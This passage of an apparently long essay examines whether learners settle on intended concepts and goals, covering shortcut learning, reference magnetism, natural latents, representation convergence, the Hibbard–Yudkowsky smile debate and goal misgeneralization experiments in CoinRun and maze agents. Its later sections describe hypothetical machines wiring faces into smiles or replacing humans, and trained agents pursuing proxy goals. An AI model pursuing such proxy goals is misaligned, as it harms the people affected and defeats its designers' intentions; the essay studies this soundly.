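With the first two changes, a network that saw 100 past positions predicted well. To find out what it had learned, the researchers checked how well a weighted sum of its internal values could reproduce various quantities. The table shows the approximate R² for networks that saw many or few positions.

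| Past positions available | Size and shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network with a long history represented Kepler's ellipse more precisely, while the one with a short history represented Newton's force more precisely. The difference is one of degree, since both networks contained a good deal of information about the ellipse and the force. We should expect this, because a planet's position and velocity determine its whole orbit.

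Two positions are enough for Newton's method because the force tells us how the planet's motion is changing. In the simulation's units, with time step Δt, a good approximation is

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous − Δt² × current / distance³,

where "distance" is the distance from the Sun. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 that is now at (1, 0), and let Δt be 0.2. Its previous position was about (0.9801, −0.1987), so the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) for the next one. The correct answer is (0.9801, 0.1987).

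Kepler's method fits an ellipse to all the past positions and continues along it. This averages out small errors in the record, whereas Newton's method relies entirely on the last two points. Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer histories predicted more accurately, and they attribute the improvement to this difference.

#### Which description is natural

Liu and colleagues favour Newton, arguing that scientific understanding requires the mechanism that produces the data as well as prediction. They have a good case on most of the earlier senses of naturalness. Newton's law also covers tides, falling apples and planets that disturb each other's orbits. Kepler's ellipses follow from it when there are only two bodies. If another star passed close to the Sun, the planets would leave their ellipses, but the law would still hold.

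Even so, force isn't the natural thing to represent for every purpose. An astronomer with a long, slightly inaccurate record of one planet would do well to fit an ellipse. All the simulated orbits were perfect ellipses, so fitting an ellipse was consistent with all the data, and it gave better predictions. If we call the ellipse a shortcut because the researchers hoped for forces, we are using "shortcut" to mean only "unintended".

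We also can't conclude that the short-history network learned the general form of Newton's law. Every simulated planet orbited a sun with the same gravitational strength, so the network had no way to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

The researchers switched the network from the ellipse to force by reducing the number of past positions it received. When it received 100 positions, it could have used Newton's method, which needs only the last two, but it mainly learned the ellipse. Removing the other 98 made the ellipse harder to fit and left force as the easier description. As with the stars and moons, the designers changed which rule was simple by changing the language.

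### Natural for the learner

A shortcut can therefore be the more natural rule for a particular learner. Position was more natural than shape for the fully connected network, in the sense that ordinary training on those pictures led it to use position. This is an objective fact about the network and the pictures together, and anyone can check it by repeating the training. The researchers wanted the network to learn shape, but their intention did not affect the result.

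For some learners, the fact about which rule is natural will be a probability rather than a single answer. When McCoy and colleagues trained BERT repeatedly, the resulting models relied on word overlap to very different degrees. No single rule was natural for BERT on those data, but there was still a fact about how often each kind of result occurred.

"The learner" also has to include much more than the type of network. The spread of the starting parameters, the batch size and the number of past positions all made a difference in these experiments. The activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, can matter too, and *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes a way to search for activation functions that give a network a more useful bias. Designers choose all of these things, often with a purpose in mind, so their purposes affect which learner they build. But they can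 still be wrong about which rule that learner will find easiest.

This kind of naturalness doesn't support the idea that spurious features are less natural, since a spurious feature may be the easiest one for a network to use. It doesn't justify shortcuts either. Mingard and colleagues may be right that networks succeed because their biases suit much of the natural world, but that claim is about many tasks taken together. In the stars and moons example, position was easy for one network to use and unavailable to the other, but neither fact affects where the next star will appear.

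## Whether learners settle on intended meanings

If a learner's inductive bias decides which rule it learns, a suitable bias might lead it to the rule its designer had in mind. Children seem to have such a bias. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear it. The hope that machines will do the same rests on an argument with four steps:

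1. Many rules fit the training data.
2. The learner's inductive bias decides which of those rules it learns.
3. That bias favours natural rules.
4. The intended meaning is the most natural of the candidates that fit.

If all four are true, the learner will settle on the intended meaning. Earlier examples support the first two. Two rules fitted all 200 arithmetic problems, and two networks learned different rules from the same stars and moons.

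Image classifiers rely partly on the background, such as the grass behind a cow, which is a problem for the claim that the bias favours natural rules. The intended rule, which is to recognise the cow itself, seems more natural, since cows have far more in common than the things people photograph on grass.

The elephant-skin example raises doubts about whether the intended meaning is the most natural candidate. No measure of naturalness clearly ranked shape above texture, so a learner with a strong preference for natural properties might choose texture. Word overlap may be similar, because whether it is more or less natural than entailment depends on the starting vocabulary. If entailment is more natural, the models that relied on overlap are instead evidence against the claim that learners are biased toward natural properties.

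Calling a rule natural whenever the learner finds it easy would protect that claim. But the intended rule would then no longer be the most natural for one of the networks that saw stars and moons, because that network found position easier. The argument works only if "natural" means the same thing in both places.

### Reference magnetism

Philosophers have a similar argument about words. People have applied the word "cow" to a limited number of animals, so their usage fits many possible meanings. According to reference magnetism, a word refers to whichever candidate best combines naturalness with fit to the word's use. Natural properties are called "magnets" because a word refers to them rather than to less natural properties that fit equally well. Lewis measures a property's naturalness by the length of its definition.

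Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, explains why use might not be enough by itself to fix what words mean. Suppose we pair a cow called Daisy with the Moon, and everything else with itself. We then reinterpret English so that "Daisy" refers to the Moon, "the Moon" refers to Daisy, and "cow" applies to a thing if its partner is a cow. "Daisy is a cow" is still true, because the Moon's partner is Daisy, who is a cow. "The Moon is a cow" is still false. If we adjust the other words in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. The new interpretation is absurd, so something other than the truth values of sentences must make it wrong. Lewis's answer is that its definitions are longer, because each has to mention the pairing.

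Williams also thinks the theory fits the way we interpret old scientific terms. Newton used "mass" without distinguishing rest mass from relativistic mass, which increases with speed. If rest mass is the more important quantity in physics, it seems right to say that Newton was talking about rest mass, even though some of his beliefs about it were false.

The labels in a training set are words too, and reference magnetism would explain why "cow" on those pictures means the animal and not the grass. But reference magnetism is a theory of what the label means, and a network can learn a different rule from the one the label expresses. If the network labels an empty meadow "cow", the theory implies that the answer is wrong, but it doesn't make the network less likely to give that answer.

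#### Objections from Schwarz and Chalmers

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis did not really hold this theory of words. In Lewis's account, meaning comes from conventions about when to utter whole sentences, and naturalness mostly helps to settle what people believe and want. For example, the behaviour of someone who orders mushroom soup is also consistent with wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis excludes this desire because it is so unnatural. Schwarz suspects that ordinary assumptions about people would be enough to rule it out. We also assume that nobody has a basic desire for a saucer of mud, even though mud is hardly less natural than soup.

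Schwarz also objects to the theory itself. He argues that if everyone in a community uses a sentence to communicate one thing, and expects others to do so, the sentence can't mean something else without their knowing it. Suppose he introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Members of the administration form a far more natural class, so under the theory "poiu" might mean only them, even if no one knew.

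The same objection applies to the claim that the intended meaning is the most natural one. A designer may want a classifier that finds anything likely to block a country road, including cows, fallen trees and parked tractors. This class is miscellaneous, but it is the one the designer means. A learner that always preferred the most natural class might learn to find only cows if the training set contained few other obstacles.

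A common argument for reference magnetism is that people once called whales "fish" and later discovered that they had been wrong. Schwarz explains this without reference magnetism. Speakers already understood "fish" to mean something like "a member of the most natural class that contains these examples", so they were prepared to exclude animals that turned out to be different inside. They don't use "bachelor" this way, so no discovery about an unmarried man's anatomy would show that he isn't a bachelor.

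Chalmers reaches a similar view in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*. "Gold" refers to the element and not to a mixed class of gold and fool's gold, but informed speakers who consider the case also say this. If naturalness could overrule speakers' considered judgements, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. Chalmers concludes that naturalness probably affects reference only where speakers give it a role.

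This makes the theory less useful for predicting what a network will learn. Someone who points at three fish and says "fish" expects a listener to look for what they really have in common. A network gets the examples without that expectation, and ordinary training rewards it for matching the labels, which it can also do by relying on grass.

### When the interpreter and the learner differ

Lewis's version depends on definitions in terms of physics, and Williams says he has no idea what such a definition of shoes or string would look like. He therefore considers measuring the length of definitions in the interpreter's own language, such as English. "Cow" then gets a very short definition, since English has a word for it.

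This creates new problems. Suppose a community has a colour word that covers roughly what we call green, but with the boundary shifted slightly towards blue. The shifted colour takes many English words to describe, while "green" takes one, so the theory could favour translating the word as "green" even though the shifted colour fits its use better. Williams calls this a kind of imperialism. He also imagines the Ectoplasmians, who live in a world made of something English has no words for. They could presumably talk about their surroundings, but we could not express what they mean in a theory based on English.

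He suggests repairing English before using it, by removing words that rest on confusions and words such as "refers", and by adding words for colours and other properties close to those it already names. He accepts that the choice of starting language would still be partly a convention. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) describes the remaining worry that a list of the things English speakers happen to have words for is arbitrary. Whether that matters depends on whether reference is supposed to explain anything.

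The shifted colour word resembles a problem in interpreting networks. Suppose a researcher uses 100 pictures to compare two readings of what a network's "cow" output responds to. Under a scoring rule invented for this example, a reading gets one penalty point for each picture that doesn't fit it and one for each word needed to state it.

| Reading of the output | Pictures that don't fit | Words in English | Total |
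|---|---|---|---|
| "Cow" | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| "Looks roughly like a cow on grass, or exactly like one anywhere" | 2 | 12 | 14 |

"Cow" is the better reading when the rules are measured in English. But a network may be able to compute either rule as a single weighted sum of features it already has. If each rule counts as one point on that basis, the totals are 9 and 3, and the reading that mentions grass is better. An interpreter who relies on English could therefore miss a shortcut because English has no short name for it.

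Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider systems whose categories have no English description. They imagine that people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather reports, traffic data and more. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which would just need a name. Or it might fit none of our existing categories, so we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

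Cappelen and Dever discuss two ways to respond. One is to find something in our own language that plays a similar role, as "I am in pain" can stand in for "ouch", although the first reports pain and the second expresses it. The other is to adopt the system's category under a new word, such as "gloobish". Defining "gloobish" as "whatever makes the system's red light flash" is easy but adds nothing to what we already knew. For the word to mean the property itself, we would have to defer to the system for its meaning, as people defer to experts for the meanings of technical terms. Cappelen and Dever doubt that this kind of deference works between people and machines.

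Their examples are hypothetical and don't show that any existing system has such categories. The fragile image patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied are perhaps the nearest real case. The possibility still matters for the four-step argument, because a category without a name can be highly natural. If some patients labeled "influenza" in the training data really have an undiscovered virus, a learner that prefers natural kinds might separate them from the rest. It would then depart from the rule its designer intended because that rule was less natural.

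### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when two agents with different concepts can be sure of translating between them. Their answer does not depend on physics or on either agent's language. They suppose that Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and that each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, called a latent. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

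- **mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), so anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part from seeing the other;
- **redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, so either part is enough to work out Λ.

Temperature is their main example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated chunks gives the temperature very precisely, which satisfies redundancy. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk gives almost no information about those in the other, which satisfies mediation.

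Now suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in the two parts, X₁ and X₂. The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation determines it. Because Bob's latent satisfies mediation, it must account for everything the two parts have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since it can be read from either part.

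No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since anyone who knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

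#### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. Bob's latent must account for the whole connection between those parts. A natural latent must also exist, and many pairs of parts don't have one, even approximately.

Even when all this holds, the guarantee is only that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's. If Bob's latent is X₁ itself, he may have stored half a photograph without sorting anything into cows and camels. Alice could work out her variable from what he has stored, but anyone could also work it out from the photograph. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to find out which words go with which latents. They also suggest that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between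 the parts. This is plausible, but they offer it only as an intuition.

#### Cows and grassland

The latent "cow" seems to meet the conditions fairly well if the two parts are the front and back of an animal. Either end is usually enough to identify a cow. Mediation is less exact, because a brown head tends to go with a brown rump. A more detailed latent that included breed and colour would mediate better.

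Grassland does about as well if the two parts are patches of a meadow. A more detailed latent could include the season and the weather. Grassland may even satisfy redundancy better, because almost any patch of meadow shows grass, whereas a patch of brown flank could belong to a horse. So both can be approximately natural latents over different parts of the same picture, and the theorem gives no reason to attach the label to one rather than the other.

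A different division makes the difficulty worse. In the pictures of cows and camels where grass matched the label 95% of the time, let X₁ be the animal and X₂ the ground behind it. Seeing either one leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the other. If the match were perfect, that uncertainty would be zero, and one variable would satisfy both conditions exactly, assuming that nothing else connected the animal with the ground. Alice might call that variable "cow" and Bob "grass", and they could translate perfectly between the words for every picture they expected to see. They would expect never to see a cow on a beach, so the theorem would not determine what they should call one.

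The other running examples don't favor the intended feature either. A single patch of an elephant shows its skin texture but not its outline, so texture satisfies redundancy more easily than shape does. In the entailment task, the obvious parts are the two sentences. Nobody can tell from the first sentence alone whether the second repeats its words or follows from it, so neither overlap nor entailment is a natural latent over that pair.

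### Whether models converge

If learners tend to find the same natural variables, models trained in different ways should form similar representations. A representation here is the list of numbers a network computes for an input on the way to its answer. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives.

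To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same inputs and found each input's nearest neighbours, the other inputs with the most similar representations. They measured the models' similarity by the average share of neighbours the two had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, even when neither had trained on the other's kind of data.

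Huh and colleagues suggest several causes of convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so general-purpose models have fewer options. Larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to include the best one. But Huh and colleagues accept that convergence may be limited because different senses can give different information. Touch, for example, reveals a thing's shape but not its colour.

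#### Correcting the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity between models' representations rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities among inputs at once, scores unrelated representations higher when they have more dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a good match by chance is more likely.

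Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs so that each picture went with the wrong caption. They repeated this many times and took τ, a score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, as the new zero. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. If the original score is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, for example, the corrected score is about 0.17.

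They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on that measure, because with 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours each, unrelated models would share only about 1% of neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

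Others disagree about how far the convergence extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that vision and language models also share large-scale relational structure, which persists after correction and generally strengthens in larger models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by listing the similarity tests they pass, and holds that the training procedure and objective determine which ones they pass.

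Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found weaker evidence for agreement on neighbours too. As they added inputs, the score collapsed unless they counted more neighbours. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a cow photograph may be the only other cow, but a large collection has thousands of cows, so the models have to agree on finer details. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share a coarse division of the world but show no convergence on fine detail. They also found that the trend towards greater agreement levels off for recent language models.

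*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' representations were most alike in the layers that process the input and on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Models with random parameters scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Much of the similarity may therefore come from shared architecture, and training may make the models less alike.

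#### Agreement on a shortcut

Even strong convergence would not show that models settle on intended meanings, because they could converge on a shortcut, as McCoy and colleagues' four language models did on word overlap and Shah and colleagues' four networks did on the digit. Similarity scores can also fail to distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. If one model represents only the animal and another only the ground, both will separate pictures of cows on grass from pictures of camels on sand, so their neighbours will match perfectly. The test set would need some cows on sand or camels on grass to tell the models apart.

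*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) connects this with an older problem in philosophy. Jerry Fodor considered a brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light. He asked what makes the state represent dogs and not dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses. Its correlation with what the person sees can't answer this, because the state occurs in both cases. Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores have the same problem, since these scores compare patterns of correlation. They favour theories on which the content of a state depends on its function, including what other parts of the system do with it. On such a theory, researchers need to find out both whether a network has a feature and how the network uses it.

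### Having a concept and using it

A network can compute something that identifies cows and still base its answer on the grass. The networks that predicted planetary positions likewise carried information about both ellipses and forces. Having a concept is also a matter of degree. Every photograph of a cow contains enough information to identify the animal, so the useful measure is how much work a network has already done to extract that information.

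The usual test looks at a classifier's last layer, which adds up the features computed by the earlier layers, each with its own weight. Suppose that the bird in a picture contributes +1 if it looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, and that the background contributes +1 for water and −1 for land. A network might compute

score = 1 × bird + 3 × background,

and answer "waterbird" if the score is positive. For a waterbird on land the score is 1 − 3 = −2, so the answer is wrong. If we change the weights to 3 and 0, the score is 3 and the answer is right, although the network still computes the same two features.

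Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with real networks. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on the Waterbirds pictures, where the background usually matches the bird. They then froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures where every combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose from about 75% to about 93%, while average accuracy fell from about 98% to 94%. The average fell because it gives most weight to pictures where the background matches the bird.

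In another of their tests, the background matched the bird in every training picture, so nothing in the training data favoured the bird over the background. On ordinary test pictures, the network was right only about 38% of the time for the hardest combination of bird and background. When the researchers removed the backgrounds, its accuracy was about 94% even for the worst group. The network could therefore recognise birds well, but it relied on the background when there was one.

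This is good evidence that a learner can rely on a shortcut and still represent the intended concept. It also suggests a weaker version of the four-step argument. A learner's bias may lead it to represent many of the features that predict a label, including the intended one. The designer then only has to select that feature, which takes far fewer examples than learning it from scratch.

But the designer still makes the selection. The new last layer did not rely on the background because Kirichenko and colleagues chose pictures in which background did not predict the label. If they had instead labeled the pictures by background and balanced the birds, the same procedure would have produced a habitat classifier. The earlier layers could support either classifier, so what the network had learned did not determine which meaning was intended.

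#### Where the bird features came from

The networks had also trained on ImageNet before they saw any Waterbirds pictures. ImageNet includes dozens of kinds of bird against many backgrounds, so the networks may have learned to recognise birds there and kept the ability. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier training and architecture greatly affect how useful a network's features are after its last layer is replaced. The Waterbirds result is therefore weaker evidence about what a network would learn from a biased dataset alone.

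In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical images as well and found that it can improve accuracy on the hardest group while leaving the model susceptible to the spurious feature. This can happen, for example, if a single number in the last layer responds to both bird and background. No weight on that number can then keep the bird and drop the background, unless other features cancel the response to the background.

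Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, so they fit the new classifier to features from all the layers. An intended feature missing from the last layer may thus still be present in an earlier one, though the designer has to do more work to find it.

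## Whether learners settle on intended goals

A classifier only labels things, but other systems act, and their designers care about the results. Researchers usually infer such a system's goal from the results it keeps producing when conditions change. Several goals can fit the same training, just as several rules can fit the same set of labelled pictures. Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent system to settle on the goal its designer meant, and an early dispute about this used smiles as the example.

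### Teaching a machine to value smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, to reward them for making people happy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that such a machine might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person and, if it was powerful enough, fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that this objection combines two incompatible assumptions: that the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy, and that it can't tell a smiley from a human face, which even simple networks can learn to do. *Debunking Fallacies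 in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay, sides with Hibbard and suggests that most people would too.

In an email to Hibbard, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell the two apart. It can detect that two pictures differ by comparing their pixels, but to decide which counts as a smile it needs a boundary, and the pictures don't determine where that boundary runs. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) calculates the number of possible boundaries for black-and-white images 256 pixels square. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of ways to divide them into two groups is 2 to the power of that number. Any realistic training set leaves a vast number of these divisions open.

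Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a story about the US Army that he says may not be true. Researchers trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of forest. It did well on photographs they had kept back from training but failed the army's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise clouds. If they had wanted a cloud detector, they could have used the same photographs, and a network that learned to find tanks would have been the failure. Yudkowsky adds that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way on the same examples. His story applies the earlier argument about waterbirds and habitats to goals.

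By 2006 Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition and wanted the machine to keep learning from people what happiness is. This is a better answer than the charge of inconsistency because new labels can settle new cases. For example, a few labeled photographs of cows on beaches can teach a cow classifier to recognize cows there. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then have to distinguish people's approval from imitations of it, such as tiny speakers repeating "Yes! Good job!"

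He also thought early results would be misleading. A weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so smiles predict happiness about as well as grass predicts cows. Once the machine is powerful enough to wire people's faces into permanent smiles, smiles no longer predict happiness, and even a perfect smile detector would be the wrong source of reward.

### A boundary that depends on values

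A companion essay by Yudkowsky, *Unnatural Categories*, calls a category unnatural if where we draw its boundary depends sensitively on what we value. Suppose one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves enough for the body to go on breathing in hospital. We call only the brain poison fatal. Yudkowsky argues that we do so because we care more about brains, not because the distinction helps us to predict anything. Similarly, a machine could not learn from photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece how to classify a patient with severe brain damage on life support, because nobody in ancient Greece had to decide such a case.

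"Paperclip" seems more natural, because we can test a doubtful object by trying to hold papers together with it. But if a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, this test won't settle whether microscopic ones count. A reader commenting on *Unnatural Categories* explains that people ordinarily need a category to work only for the things around them, and can invent a new one when their surroundings change. But someone who communicates a goal must also communicate how it applies to things that don't exist yet.

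Here the intended concept is less natural than the shortcut, which reverses the usual criticism that models rely on something less natural than what was intended. "Has the shape of a smile" needs only a short description, while "a smile of the kind we want more of" depends on much of what people value. A learner with a strong preference for natural categories would therefore tend to miss the intended goal.

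| Case | Shape of a smile | Human smile | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend smiles at good news | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A molecular smiley | Yes | No | No |
| A machine wires someone's face into a smile | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Someone smiles because an electrode stimulates the brain's pleasure centre | Yes | Yes | People disagree |

Human smiles, however, have common causes in muscles, nerves and feelings, so by Boyd's account of kinds they form a cluster that leaves out molecular smileys. A learner that favoured such clusters could exclude the smileys without knowing what anyone wants. The electrode is therefore a better example for Yudkowsky of a boundary that depends on values. The person's muscles and feelings may be much like those of someone who has heard good news, but whether this counts as happiness worth having is partly a moral question.

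### What language models can already classify

Later readers of Yudkowsky have pointed out that language models now answer no when asked whether filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces would be good. He had also mocked the idea of teaching a machine chess by training a network on winning and losing games, but networks trained on moves or positions now play well.

These successes weaken the argument from the number of possible boundaries. Which boundary a learner settles on depends on its inductive bias, as Yudkowsky accepts, and not on how many boundaries are possible. The bias of language models seems to suit such cases better than he expected. Language models also learn from a huge amount of writing about what people value, which is much better evidence than a set of labelled faces.

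The usual reply is that a model can represent a category without pursuing it. A model's answer about smileys shows that it represents the distinction, but not that it would act on it, just as a network can recognise birds and still rely on the background. Yudkowsky's defenders add that he always expected a superintelligent machine to understand what people meant.

That defence is only partly convincing, because *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as one of communication and argues that no training data can fully convey the boundary of a category like "good". This problem now looks easier for cases that people agree about, since a designer may be able to select a boundary that the model already represents. But there may be no agreed boundary for cases that people dispute or have never considered.

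### How much depends on shared concepts

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces most of the disagreement between them to the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the structure of the world leads very different learners to many of the same concepts. (Natural latents are an attempt to make the idea precise.)

If the hypothesis fails badly enough, a powerful machine has no faithful way to represent what people mean by "human" or "help". It then can't reliably follow instructions as people intend them, and researchers can't reliably interpret its plans. If its goal includes keeping humans around, it will use its own version of "humans", and it may replace us with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be a reasonable estimate in that case. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky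 is right about the hypothesis failing this way at roughly 10 to 20%. If the hypothesis broadly holds, most human concepts have usable translations, so machines could follow instructions as intended and researchers could interpret their plans.

In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky takes a less extreme position than the one Wentworth describes. He expects machines to share with humans some concepts used for prediction, such as "electron". He expects less overlap in concepts about actions, and the least in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the thinker. "Easy to understand" is reflective because it depends on who is trying to understand. Yudkowsky regards human values as heavily reflective too.

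Another commenter replies that a machine needs a good model of people's values to predict what they will do, much as knowing the correct answer helps someone predict students' mistakes. This is a good reason to expect such a machine to represent human values in some form but, as the commenter accepts, no reason to expect it to adopt them.

Yudkowsky suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably point a system at any goal its builders choose, even if the system has the right concept. Wentworth answers that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He hopes other methods will work, such as finding the part of a system that searches for plans and giving it a new target. Shared concepts may therefore be necessary for this kind of alignment, but neither writer thinks they are enough.

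### Agents that pursue another goal

Experiments with simple agents show that training can leave open which goal an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that led to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained such agents to play video games and then changed the games. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent stays competent under new conditions but pursues something other than the goal that earned reward.

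In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere in testing, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins throughout the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

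To separate a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal R:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R),

where the sum runs over possible goals. The other explanation uses a similar sum over ways of moving that have no goal. The table shows −log P for paths in a small grid, so lower numbers mean that the explanation makes the path more probable.

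| Behaviour after a change to the grid | Pursuing a goal | No goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the target used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets stuck after memorising its moves | 72 | 69 |
| Always reaches the target | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The calculation shows that an agent heading for the old position is pursuing a goal. But it shows the same for an agent that reaches the target, so the researchers still need the intended reward to tell which agent has the wrong goal.

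Even within one agent, different components may have different goals. In the CoinRun agents, a critic estimated how promising each situation was, and an actor chose the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The critic's goal seemed to be reaching the wall, while the actor's seemed to be moving right.

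#### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues ran one experiment in which neither possible goal was clearly more natural, whereas in CoinRun one could argue that a coin is a more natural goal than the right-hand side of the screen. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red line, which matched the old target's shape, and a yellow gem, which matched its colour. Leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.

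Being yellow and being a line are both ordinary, projectible properties, and neither is clearly less natural than the other. Both predicted reward perfectly in training. The reward covered only yellow lines, so it didn't determine what the agent should do when no object had both the colour and the shape. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems. A designer who wanted yellow things would count the same behaviour as a success.

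The preference for colour was also less simple than it looked. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the images for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze without this difference and trained over 1,000 agents. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the training mazes. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

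The agents received colours as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel. An agent that used the red channel could detect a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that used the green channel could detect both. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the background textures and gave each agent a choice between a red and a green line. These choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

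Asking whether the agents preferred colour or shape therefore used human terms that only partly fitted what they had learned. Some exceptions remained unexplained. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and a different random seed could change it even when the designers' intended goal stayed the same.

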